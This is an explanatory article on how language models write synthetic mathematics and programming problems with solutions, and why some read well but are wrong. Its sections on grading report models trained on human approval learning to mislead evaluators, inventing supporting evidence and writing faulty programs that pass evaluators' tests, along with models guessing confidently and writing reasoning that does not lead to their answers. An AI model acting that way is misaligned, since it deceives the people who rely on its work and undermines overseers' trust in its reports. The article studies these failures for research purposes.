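# Coherent but Wrong Problems and Solutions in Language Models' Synthetic Training Data

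## How models write training problems, and what a coherent but wrong pair is

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and that the same model or another one later trains on. In mathematics and programming, it is often a problem followed by a worked solution. When a language model has written both, they form a synthetic pair. The model that writes the problem, the solution or both is the generator, and the model that trains on the result is the student model. Some synthetic pairs read well but are wrong because the problem has no answer as stated, a step in the solution does not follow, or the final answer is false.

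Developers use synthetic pairs mainly because good problems with reliable solutions are scarce. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) call human-written tasks and answers costly, laborious and hard to scale, and add that depending on them could keep models from surpassing human ability. Ordinary text also seldom includes every step of someone's reasoning, and generated text can fill those gaps. Training on synthetic pairs can improve test scores as well. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA describes a trial in which its researchers added generated questions and answers to a training run of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average in mathematics rose only from 87.6 to 87.9. Such gains show that the data are useful on the whole, but not how many of the pairs are correct.

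Language models now write very large amounts of training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models and about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Four of the six models share a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. For the programming data, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, wrote 259 million tasks and then wrote solutions to them. For the mathematics data, language models wrote only the solutions. The 250 million problems came from existing collections, and simple computer procedures had generated over 80% of them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar recipe, with generated solutions to mathematical problems alongside solutions to synthetic programming problems.

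Most of the K2 data went into training unverified. The team did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. It argues that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would lose more than it gained.

### From seed to student

Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a complete pipeline for mathematics in *OpenMathInstruct-2*. Their generator, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, but the sequence of steps is still typical.

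The pipeline starts from the training portions of two standard collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), which supply about 7,400 seed questions each. To get a new problem, the researchers show the generator five examples, each pairing an old question with a similar new one, and then ask it to do the same with another seed. One example pairs a question in which Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each with one in which Aiden has $35 and buys eight pencils and a notebook. The prompt asks for a problem that is "reasonable and solvable", but the generator may not produce one. The researchers then drop questions that have broken syntax or that paraphrase the tests they will later use to grade the student, which leaves about 592,000 new questions.

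The generator then samples 32 solutions per question, with some randomness so that they differ. Each consists of a reasoning trace (the written steps) and a final answer in a marked place. Every question also needs a label, the answer that the dataset stores as correct. The seed questions have labels from their human authors, but nobody has solved the new ones, so Toshniwal and colleagues label each by majority vote, using the most frequent final answer among the 32. They set no minimum number of votes, because in their trials higher minimums left less data and produced weaker students. A question could therefore enter the dataset even if its solutions gave many different answers and only a few of them matched the label.

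A verifier then selects which solutions to keep. It can be a program that compares final answers, a second model acting as judge, a suite of software tests or a checker of formal proofs. Here the main test is whether a solution matches the label. The researchers also remove solutions that have more than one marked answer, are too long or too short, or contain faulty arithmetic. The training set holds 14 million question-solution pairs, about 11 million of them on generated questions. After training on it, the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Base, scored 67.8% on the MATH test, compared with 51.9% for Meta's own tuned version of the same model.

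No step in this sequence establishes that a new question has an answer. The syntax filter checks only the wording, and the vote produces a label for any question the generator responds to.

Other pipelines add or change steps. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also checks the data format and removes duplicates. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to write variations on GSM8K questions and the stronger GPT-5.2 to solve them. Huang and colleagues train one copy of a base model to pose questions and another copy to answer them. They repeat the cycle of generating, filtering and training, called a round, several times.

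### How the student learns from the pairs

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce every token of the given solutions, including those in unsound steps. Pre-training on synthetic pairs uses the same kind of imitation, but on a larger scale and with other text mixed in.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student writes its own attempts at a problem instead of learning from a stored solution. A program compares each final answer with the label, or runs the code against tests. Huang and colleagues give an attempt a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not, and training then makes the kinds of attempt with higher rewards more likely. The reasoning trace is not rewarded separately. If the label is false, a correct attempt gets 0 and an attempt with the same wrong answer gets 1.

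A pseudo-label is a label that comes from a model's own answers with no outside check. Huang and colleagues sample ten answers to each generated question from the model they are about to train, and use the most frequent one as the label. Training then rewards the model for giving that answer. This can work well when the majority is usually right, but agreement among a model's answers is not the same kind of evidence as a proof or a measurement.

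Developers often combine the methods. NVIDIA's recipe for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for example, runs supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A student model can therefore learn from a faulty pair in either stage, by copying its text during fine-tuning or by being rewarded for matching its label during reinforcement learning.

### The tank that never fills

The following pair is made up for illustration. The problem reads: "An empty tank holds 200 litres. Water flows in at 12 litres a minute and drains out at 15 litres a minute. How long does the tank take to fill?"

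The solution reads: "The two flows work against each other, so we take their difference, 15 − 12 = 3 litres a minute. The tank holds 200 litres, so it is full after 200 ÷ 3 ≈ 66.7 minutes."

Someone checking the pair casually would find little wrong with it. Both calculations are right, the units agree, and the solution uses every number in the problem. It takes the difference of two opposing flows, which is the textbook method, and gives one final answer in the expected form and of a believable size. A filter for bad arithmetic, stray formatting or excessive length would not remove the pair.

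But the drain removes water faster than the pipe supplies it, so the tank stays empty. If *V* is the volume after *t* minutes, taking the rates literally gives *V* = (12 − 15)*t* = −3*t*, and setting *V* = 200 gives *t* ≈ −66.7. The solution has the right magnitude but drops the minus sign. Substituting the answer back would expose the error if one kept track of direction, because in 66.7 minutes 800 litres flow in and the drain could remove 1,000.

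Real pipelines produce similar problems. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* notes that the generated questions occasionally had negative, zero or non-integer answers. Such an answer can be correct, since a bank balance can be negative, but in a story about marbles or bus passengers it usually means that the numbers do not fit the story.

### Three faults, together or apart

The tank pair contains three distinct faults. First, the problem is ill-posed. An ill-posed problem has no determinate answer because a condition is missing, contradictory or ambiguous. Here the question assumes that the tank fills, which the stated rates contradict. Second, the solution contains an invalid step, treating a net loss of 3 litres a minute as a net gain. Third, the final answer is false. Slightly changed versions of the example, also made up, show that these faults need not occur together.

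| Flow in and out (litres a minute) | Solution | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 15 in, 12 out | 15 − 12 = 3; 200 ÷ 3 ≈ 66.7; answer 66.7 minutes | None |
| 15 in, 12 out | The same working, but a copying slip turns the answer into 76.6 minutes | False final answer |
| 15 in, 12 out | 15 − 12 = 4; 200 ÷ 4 ≈ 66.7; answer 66.7 minutes | Invalid steps |
| 12 in, 15 out | The drain outpaces the inflow, so the tank never fills | Ill-posed problem |
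| 12 in, 15 out | 15 − 12 = 3; 200 ÷ 3 ≈ 66.7; answer 66.7 minutes | All three |

The original question could reasonably be read as a trick question with the answer "never", and the border between a trick and a defect is not sharp. On that reading, the pair has two faults instead of three, but it is still wrong because the stored solution gives a number. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of faulty synthetic mathematics, also labels questions and answers separately, with finer classes within each.

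A solution with invalid steps and a correct result needs its own name, right answer with wrong reasoning, because a verifier that checks only final answers accepts it. Toshniwal and colleagues give an example from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Base. The problem is to find the probability of rolling a total of 15 with two eight-sided dice. Only two of the 64 possible rolls give 15, a 7 with an 8 and an 8 with a 7, so the probability is 2/64, or 1/32. The model's solution also counts two rolls, but lists them as 3 with 12 and 4 with 11, which eight-sided dice cannot produce. It then divides 2 by 64 to get 1/32. An answer matcher would mark this correct, and a model fine-tuned on the solution would learn to imitate its invalid reasoning as well as its correct answer.

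### Hallucination and invented facts

Researchers often call such faults hallucinations, a term with several uses. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adopts the broadest, which covers any output that is plausible but incorrect. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) define hallucination as content that lacks support under the task's own frame of reference, and they record unsupported premises separately from invalid inferences. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) makes much the same distinction between factual hallucination, which stems from missing or wrong knowledge, and logic-based hallucination, in which the stated facts may all be correct but the inference fails.

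The term reasoning hallucination comes closest to describing the coherent but wrong pair. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it for traces that are logically coherent but contain incorrect content and lead to a persuasive but faulty conclusion. Their wording describes a factual error, which fits the tank example less well than Yu and colleagues' notion of an invalid inference. The broad sense of hallucination is convenient for synthetic pairs, as long as it does not blur the difference between an invented fact and a step that does not follow.

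*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Personalized Community Question Answering* (2024) describes an invented fact. A model answered a question about a film with the title "Il lupo perde il pelo", which is a popular Italian saying but not the title of any known film. A search of a film database would reveal this. A search wouldn't reveal the mistake in the tank solution, because its figures all come from the problem or from correct arithmetic. A reader can find that mistake only by checking whether the water level rises or falls.

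## Why a wrong solution can read like a right one

The solution to the tank problem reads well because nearly every sentence in it would also fit a correct solution to a similar problem. Language models learn to write solutions by learning which words tend to follow others, and a step's wording does not always show whether the step is valid.

### Likely text and valid text

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the actual next tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts what people wrote. If most solutions in the training text are correct, reducing the loss teaches the model a good deal of mathematics, because a model that can add predicts sums better than one that cannot.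 But the loss has no separate penalty for an invalid step. Textbook tanks with an inlet and a drain presumably fill up more often than they empty, so after "the two flows work against each other" a likely continuation is to subtract the smaller rate from the larger, even when the drain is faster.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training only on text without errors would not be enough to keep a model from generating errors. They consider a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or erroneous, and a model trained only on valid ones. Their theorem links the rate at which such a model generates errors to its performance on the seemingly easier task of telling valid texts from erroneous ones.

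They call this task "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test texts come from the training distribution and are therefore valid, and the other half are random errors, each equally likely. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If there are |*E*| possible errors, the model counts as accepting a text when it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as rejecting it otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of texts it wrongly accepts or rejects. The lower bound is then:

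error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the probability that a text sampled from the model is erroneous, and |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The term *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of the texts the model accepts under the model and their total probability under the training distribution.

In the version of the theorem that includes prompts, the ratio is the number of valid responses to a single question divided by the number of erroneous ones. For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005. If, for illustration, the model misclassifies 10% of responses and *δ* is 0.01, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 18%.

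The proof treats texts above and below the threshold of 1/|*E*| separately. The classifier wrongly accepts any erroneous text above the threshold. The model generates such a text with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, but the text appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|), because errors make up half the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

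Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. The training distribution gives these texts twice the weight that the test does, and a calibrated model must give texts below the threshold about the same total probability as the training distribution does. Only a little of that probability, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, can go to valid texts, because there are |*V*| of them and none gets more than 1/|*E*|, so the rest must go to errors.

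The argument depends on *δ* being small, and ordinary pre-training tends to make it so. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so the model could not yet be at a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* is exactly the steepness of the loss under this rescaling. A model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up with *δ* close to zero.

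A model can confuse valid texts with erroneous ones when the facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pre-trained model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. In other cases, the model represents the problem badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write a long reasoning trace before it answers), spelled the word out and counted one. The mistake in the tank solution is closer to the counting error than to a wrong answer about a birthday, because solving the problem requires no rare fact.

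The bound applies to models that have only been pre-trained. It depends on calibration, which later training can break. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would make no errors, although it would be a poor model of human text. Most generators in synthetic data pipelines have had further training, so the theorem explains where their tendency to err comes from but sets no minimum for their error rate.

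The formula's values are also hard to estimate for worked solutions. A correct solution has a vast number of possible phrasings, so |*V*| is no longer 2, and the bound means little unless erroneous solutions greatly outnumber valid ones. The theorem also does not distinguish a solution with one slip from one with ten.

### Small errors over many steps

A long solution has many steps that could be wrong. If each step has a 98% chance of being valid, independently of the others, a 20-step solution has a 0.98^20, or about 67%, chance of being valid throughout. About a third of such solutions contain at least one invalid step, yet someone who checked one step at random would find it valid 98% of the time.

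*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of completing it without error falls to a given level *s*. With a step accuracy of *p*, that length is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For an even chance, this is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%. Halving the rate of bad steps roughly doubles the length of the solutions a model can complete, so gains that look small on short problems matter a great deal on long ones.

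The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Real errors probably cluster in hard problems. If steps never fail in half of the problems and are 96% reliable in the other half, the average is still 98%, but about 72% of 20-step solutions are fully valid instead of 67%. With self-correction, some of the other solutions would still reach a correct answer. If one mistake made the next more likely, flawed solutions would contain more errors, but the share of solutions with no errors would not fall.

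Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge and no plan. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without written reasoning.

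The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with the length of the history, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce likely continuations, and a history full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

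Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But their reasoning traces did not refer back to those answers. In a worked solution, a step often has to use the result of the one before it, so a model cannot avoid the effect by ignoring what it has already written.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write a single flawed opening step for each of 100 competition problems, and the small model Qwen3-4B continued from there. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 41% of standard problems but only 19% of those with a flawed opening. Including flawed openings in the training raised the 19% to 24%. With only 100 problems, that gain could be due to chance, but the gap between 41% and 19% is much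 less likely to be.

### How far models correct themselves

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" and revise what they have written. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found this ability to be quite strong. They interrupted the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points and inserted wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters or other disruptions. Each model then continued its own trace eight times. In most conditions, a majority of the eight continuations reached the correct answer for nearly every problem. Larger models recovered better, and early disruptions did more harm than late ones. Recovery lengthened some traces to more than three times their usual length.

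Every model had already solved all the problems in that experiment, which separates the effect of the disruption from inability but also means that the models had a correct route available. The errors came from outside the models, whereas a model's own mistake is a step to which it gave a high probability.

A model trained to recognise planted errors can still miss the errors that models make naturally, as Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. In some solutions they planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They also trained a second copy of each model on clean solutions and collected the errors it made. On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model trained with planted errors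 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors and corrected 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original one.

The planted errors in multiplication were fairly realistic; given 10,000 attempts, the program that planted them reproduced over 95% of the natural errors exactly. The models still learned to spot planted errors much better than natural ones, apparently because natural errors depend on the surrounding calculation in ways that planted ones do not. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and much larger ones may well do better.

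The decline from planted to natural errors also appears in reasoning models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the conclusion of a model's trace with its final answer. When no errors were planted, at most 1.9% of a model's responses had a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer. The model with that highest rate reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its traces, so it corrected about one in nine of them. The comparison leaves out errors that a model corrected before the end of its trace, so it understates self-correction overall.

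How much reasoning models gain from recovering from errors depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a model still gets the right answer after at least one detected failure in its reasoning. On tasks that call for step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models, though their rate on one set of visual puzzles was only 23%. On a logic test that depends more on recognising patterns, the ordinary models recovered more often.

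Noticing the error seems to be a large part of the difficulty. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examines 15,200 solutions from four older open-weight models and identifies failure to monitor their own work as the main bottleneck. Even when the researchers pointed to the error, the models solved fewer than 40% of problems.

Current models also struggle to undo mistakes when they act as agents, carrying out tasks through software. In *SecondChance* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 16% of cases on its own and in 27% with a repair plan. These figures are weak evidence about mathematics, where a model can freely cross out a bad line, because an agent may have taken an action that nobody can reverse.

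*Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a method that teaches models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to repair their own mistakes. These models did better on hard reasoning tests than models trained only on solutions with correct answers. A generator's ability to correct itself therefore depends partly on its training, and readers cannot infer it from phrases such as "let me check".

### Steps that do not lead to the answer

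The written steps in a solution do not always produce its answer. A model can arrive at an answer in its internal calculations and then write steps that fit it, as a student might work backwards from the answer at the end of the book. The dice solution in the previous section, which reaches the right probability from impossible rolls, looks like an example of this.

Phan and colleagues found that models can write wrong steps and still give the right answer. They planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, near the start of traces by DeepSeek-R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On grade-school problems, the models left the error in place, carried it through to a wrong conclusion in the trace and then gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. On harder competition problems, 41% to 59% of responses combined a wrong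 trace with a right answer. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected 42.7% of the errors in the grade-school problems and 81.9% in the competition problems.

To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the researchers repeated the test with new, unpublished problems, and the pattern remained. It also remained when they hid the question, so the models had only the faulty trace to work from. They conclude that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it. In synthetic data, a correct answer can therefore come with a trace whose reasoning leads to a different answer.

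This shows that an answer need not come from the written steps, but it doesn't show that the model chose the answer first. Phan and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models left out their real reasons or gave misleading explanations. More indirect evidence comes from what models write once they have an answer. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 mathematical solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked each place where a possible answer appeared. Over 90% of the passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

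Many of the unchanged answers were correct, and a sound check should confirm a correct answer. Still, the text after the first answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens and improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This text adds much less evidence than its length suggests, because a model usually repeats or justifies its first answer whether or not that answer is right. It still makes a solution look more careful, and a reader might mistake it for independent verification.

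### Rewards for guessing and for persuasive form

The way developers grade models can add to the problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is right with probability *q* then scores *q* points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so guessing is better even if *q* is tiny. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, guessing is better only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, for example, *q* must be above 75%.

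Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose models and training methods partly by scores on such tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can create the same incentive to guess during training. In *R-Zero*, Huang and colleagues use a reward of 1 or 0, so an honest "I could not solve this" earns no more than a confident wrong solution.

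A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect on four leading models of late 2025. The models answered 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then added a simple check: each model answered twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two versions inconsistent. The table gives the mean score per question, first with no penalty for wrong answers and then with a 1-point penalty.

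| Model | No penalty, without check | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's plain accuracy but improved its score when errors were penalized, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Explaining the scoring in the question did not fully stop the models from guessing too often. Even when told that errors would carry the equivalent of a 3- or 9-point penalty, all four guessed so often that their scores without the check were negative, worse than if they had never answered.

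More recent models differ widely in how much they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Evidently, a capable model need not guess often. The test concerns facts, however, and a model that admits it does not know a date may still present a doubtful derivation with confidence.

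Graders can also reward the form of an answer over its content. Kalai and colleagues note that some tests use language models as graders, and that these models may occasionally mark a wrong but confident answer as correct. People make this mistake too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people are likely to approve of. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or programs written to solve set problems.

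The training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not at doing the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong responses rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. Among other things, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Those models are now old, and the size of the effect may be different in current ones. But rewarding approval from people with little time to check was enough to produce this behavior without any instruction to deceive.

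## How a generated problem can be unsolvable and still receive an answer

A generator can pose a problem that has no answer. The model asked to solve it, often the same model, may give an answer anyway.

### Where ill-posed problems come from

Many ill-posed problems arise when a generator rewrites a seed problem and changes a number but not the conditions that depend on it. Suppose that in the seed Lily gets 8 cookies, eats 5 and then gets 3 more. If the rewrite changes the 8 to a 3, Lily eats 5 cookies when she has only 3. *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (Rahman, Ye and colleagues, 2024) opens with this faulty version and notes that many models calculate 3 − 5 + 3 = 1. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* used GPT-5.4 to adjust the numbers in invalid pairs until the answers were positive integers. Such a check on the answer's form would not catch the error here, because 1 is already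 a positive integer.

A rewrite can also drop a condition. If three pens and two notebooks cost $12 and a pen costs $2, a notebook costs $3. If the rewrite omits the pen's price, a notebook could cost any amount below $6. In a programming task, the dropped condition may be a rule for breaking ties. A task that asks for the most frequent word in a text has two right answers when two words tie, but the stored tests may accept only one.

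Sometimes two conditions conflict even though each is reasonable by itself. A rectangle with a perimeter of 20 cm cannot have an area of 30 cm², because the largest possible area is 25 cm², that of a square. But if the problem asks for the diagonal, the usual algebra still gives an answer. The two sides add up to 10 and multiply to 30, so the square of the diagonal is 10² − 2 × 30 = 40, and the diagonal is about 6.3 cm. This calculation doesn't require finding the sides, which would have to be complex numbers.

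Such a contradiction may not be noticeable from the problem's style. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a method in which a model deliberately plans a contradiction, then writes a new problem around it in the style and complexity of the seed problem. The model that checked the results received the plan along with the problem, which an ordinary filter does not have.

Requests for harder problems can also produce ones that nobody can solve. A seed problem might be to find the fourth prime number of the form 2ⁿ − 1, which is 127. A generator told to make the problem harder might change "fourth" to "hundredth". The new problem is coherent, but mathematicians have found only about fifty such primes, so nobody can supply a correct label.

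In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the trade-off between difficulty and solvability. They gave models simple problems and asked up to eight times, "Can you make it more difficult?" As the questions got harder, the share that were solvable fell. It fell steeply for small models, while the much larger GLM-4.6 kept most of its questions solvable. A model judged solvability, so the researchers also had three PhD-level experts review 200 questions. The experts found that 82% of the questions the pipeline had accepted were sound and that 90% of its rejections were correct. Some of the wrongly rejected questions were valid problems too hard for the checking model.

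Scoring a generator by how many solvers fail can favor broken problems, because a problem without an answer gets the top score. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) uses such a score for programming tasks, so it rejects any rewrite that drops a bound or a tie-break rule, changes the answer or makes the task unsolvable. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) points out that a generator that targets the weak spots of language models is itself likely to make mistakes there.

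Strong recent models seem to write far fewer invalid problems. In *MathDuels*, by Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), 19 models wrote 570 problems meant to defeat the other models, and a verifier excluded only 11, about 2%. The true share of invalid problems may be somewhat higher, because the verifier was itself a model, GPT-5.4, and it examined a problem only if at least one solver disagreed with the answer from the model that wrote it. It did not examine roughly 39% of the remaining problems, because all solvers agreed with the writer's answer.

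The order in which the problem and solution are written also matters. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a method for programming tasks that changes a working solution and then writes a problem to fit it. With the same generator, this produced more valid tasks than starting from the problem statement. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a similar method for mathematics, which hides a known value and asks for it. The stored answer is then correct by construction, but it may not be the only correct one. If the hidden value is 7 and the only condition is that its square is 49, −7 is also correct.

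### Why the solver answers anyway

Almost all problems in standard collections have answers, and models are usually prompted to put a final answer in a marked place. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a model gets nothing for declining. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable mathematics problems and more likely to answer them with confidence.

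Models also seem to notice missing information more readily than false information. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to give a total in dollars for 14 items, but the question left out their price. When the question added that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not determine the total. When the question instead supplied an invented price of $3, the model answered $42. That answer is defensible if the question was hypothetical, as its opening words, "Given that", might suggest. But on questions about a passage, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented premise, which they would not need to do if they were treating the premise as hypothetical.

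*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) provides similar evidence. On its new set of 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, several models handled a removed number better than an altered condition or qualifier. An impossible problem that supplies every number, like the tank problem, gives a model no missing value to notice.

### TreeCut: removing one necessary condition

*TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) measured how often models invent an answer when a problem lacks one necessary condition. A program writes the problems, so the experimenter knows what is missing. Each problem is a tree of food prices. The root gives one price directly, and every other branch is an equation that links two prices. For example, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. Starting from the burger's price, a solver finds that three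 scrambled eggs cost $28 − $4 = $24, so one costs $8 and the sandwich costs $24 − $13 = $11.

To make the problem unanswerable, the program removes one equation on this path, such as the one between burgers and eggs. That leaves a single equation with two unknown prices. The prompt included an instruction to answer "unknown" if the conditions were insufficient. The table shows how often two of the six models gave an answer anyway. Each path length had 500 problems.

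| Steps from the root to the requested price | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 44.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 25.2% |
| 6 | 47.4% | 19.2% |
| 8 | 64.0% | 25.6% |

Both models are now far behind current ones, but they failed in different ways. GPT-4o did worse as the path grew longer. In a separate test with eight-step paths, its rate exceeded 70% when the missing equation was near the middle. The reasoning model o3-mini did worst on the shortest problems, although it solved every answerable problem in a comparison set.

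Ouyang then added six worked examples to the prompt, three of them unanswerable. The rate at which o3-mini invented an answer fell to between 2.4% and 3.6%, while GPT-4o still invented an answer to 51% of the longest problems. Apparently o3-mini could detect the missing information but needed to be shown that "unknown" was an acceptable answer. GPT-4o more often lost track of which prices the conditions determined.

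The written solutions support this. In one problem, a lasagna at a restaurant called Urban Plate costs $6, and the other figures imply that a pizza there costs $15. At a second restaurant, a pizza and three lasagnas cost $48, and the solver must find the price of a lasagna there. o3-mini wrote that dishes with the same name usually cost the same everywhere in such puzzles, so it used $15 for the second restaurant's pizza and got $11 for the lasagna. That contradicts its assumption, because a lasagna costs $6 at Urban Plate. Ouyang checked 20 of o3-mini's invented answers to the shortest problems and found this kind of assumption in all of them.

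GPT-4o filled the gap without stating an assumption. In one solution, it defined separate symbols for the price of a fruit tart at two restaurants, then used one restaurant's price in an equation about the other and concluded that a burger cost $6. On a longer problem, o3-mini misquoted a condition, moving the scrambled eggs to a different restaurant so that the equations could be solved. A filter could search for openly stated assumptions, but a swapped symbol or a misquoted condition looks like an ordinary step.

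### Faulty problems and "blind solvers"

Rahman and colleagues tested ten models on a wider range of faults, including contradictions, missing information and violations of common sense. They use the term "blind solver" for a model that calculates without noticing such a fault. To build the test, they had GPT-4 turn 2,000 valid competition problems into unsolvable ones. They kept the 635 that GPT-4 judged to be unsolvable but hard to recognise as such. Human annotators confirmed 363 of these and found that the other 272 could be solved. GPT-4 therefore had poor control over whether its problems had answers, even when its task was to write unsolvable ones.

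In one faulty problem, eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932, and so do fourteen pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold. Buying more of both goods cannot leave the total price unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless gave $5,825 as the cost of five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold. That answer follows from the two equations, but only if feathers cost −$233 a pound.

Without a hint, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pointed out the fault in 33% of the problems, and the worst, a specialized mathematics model, in 5%. These rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary faulty problems, because the selection favored faults that GPT-4 had missed. All ten models are also now old.

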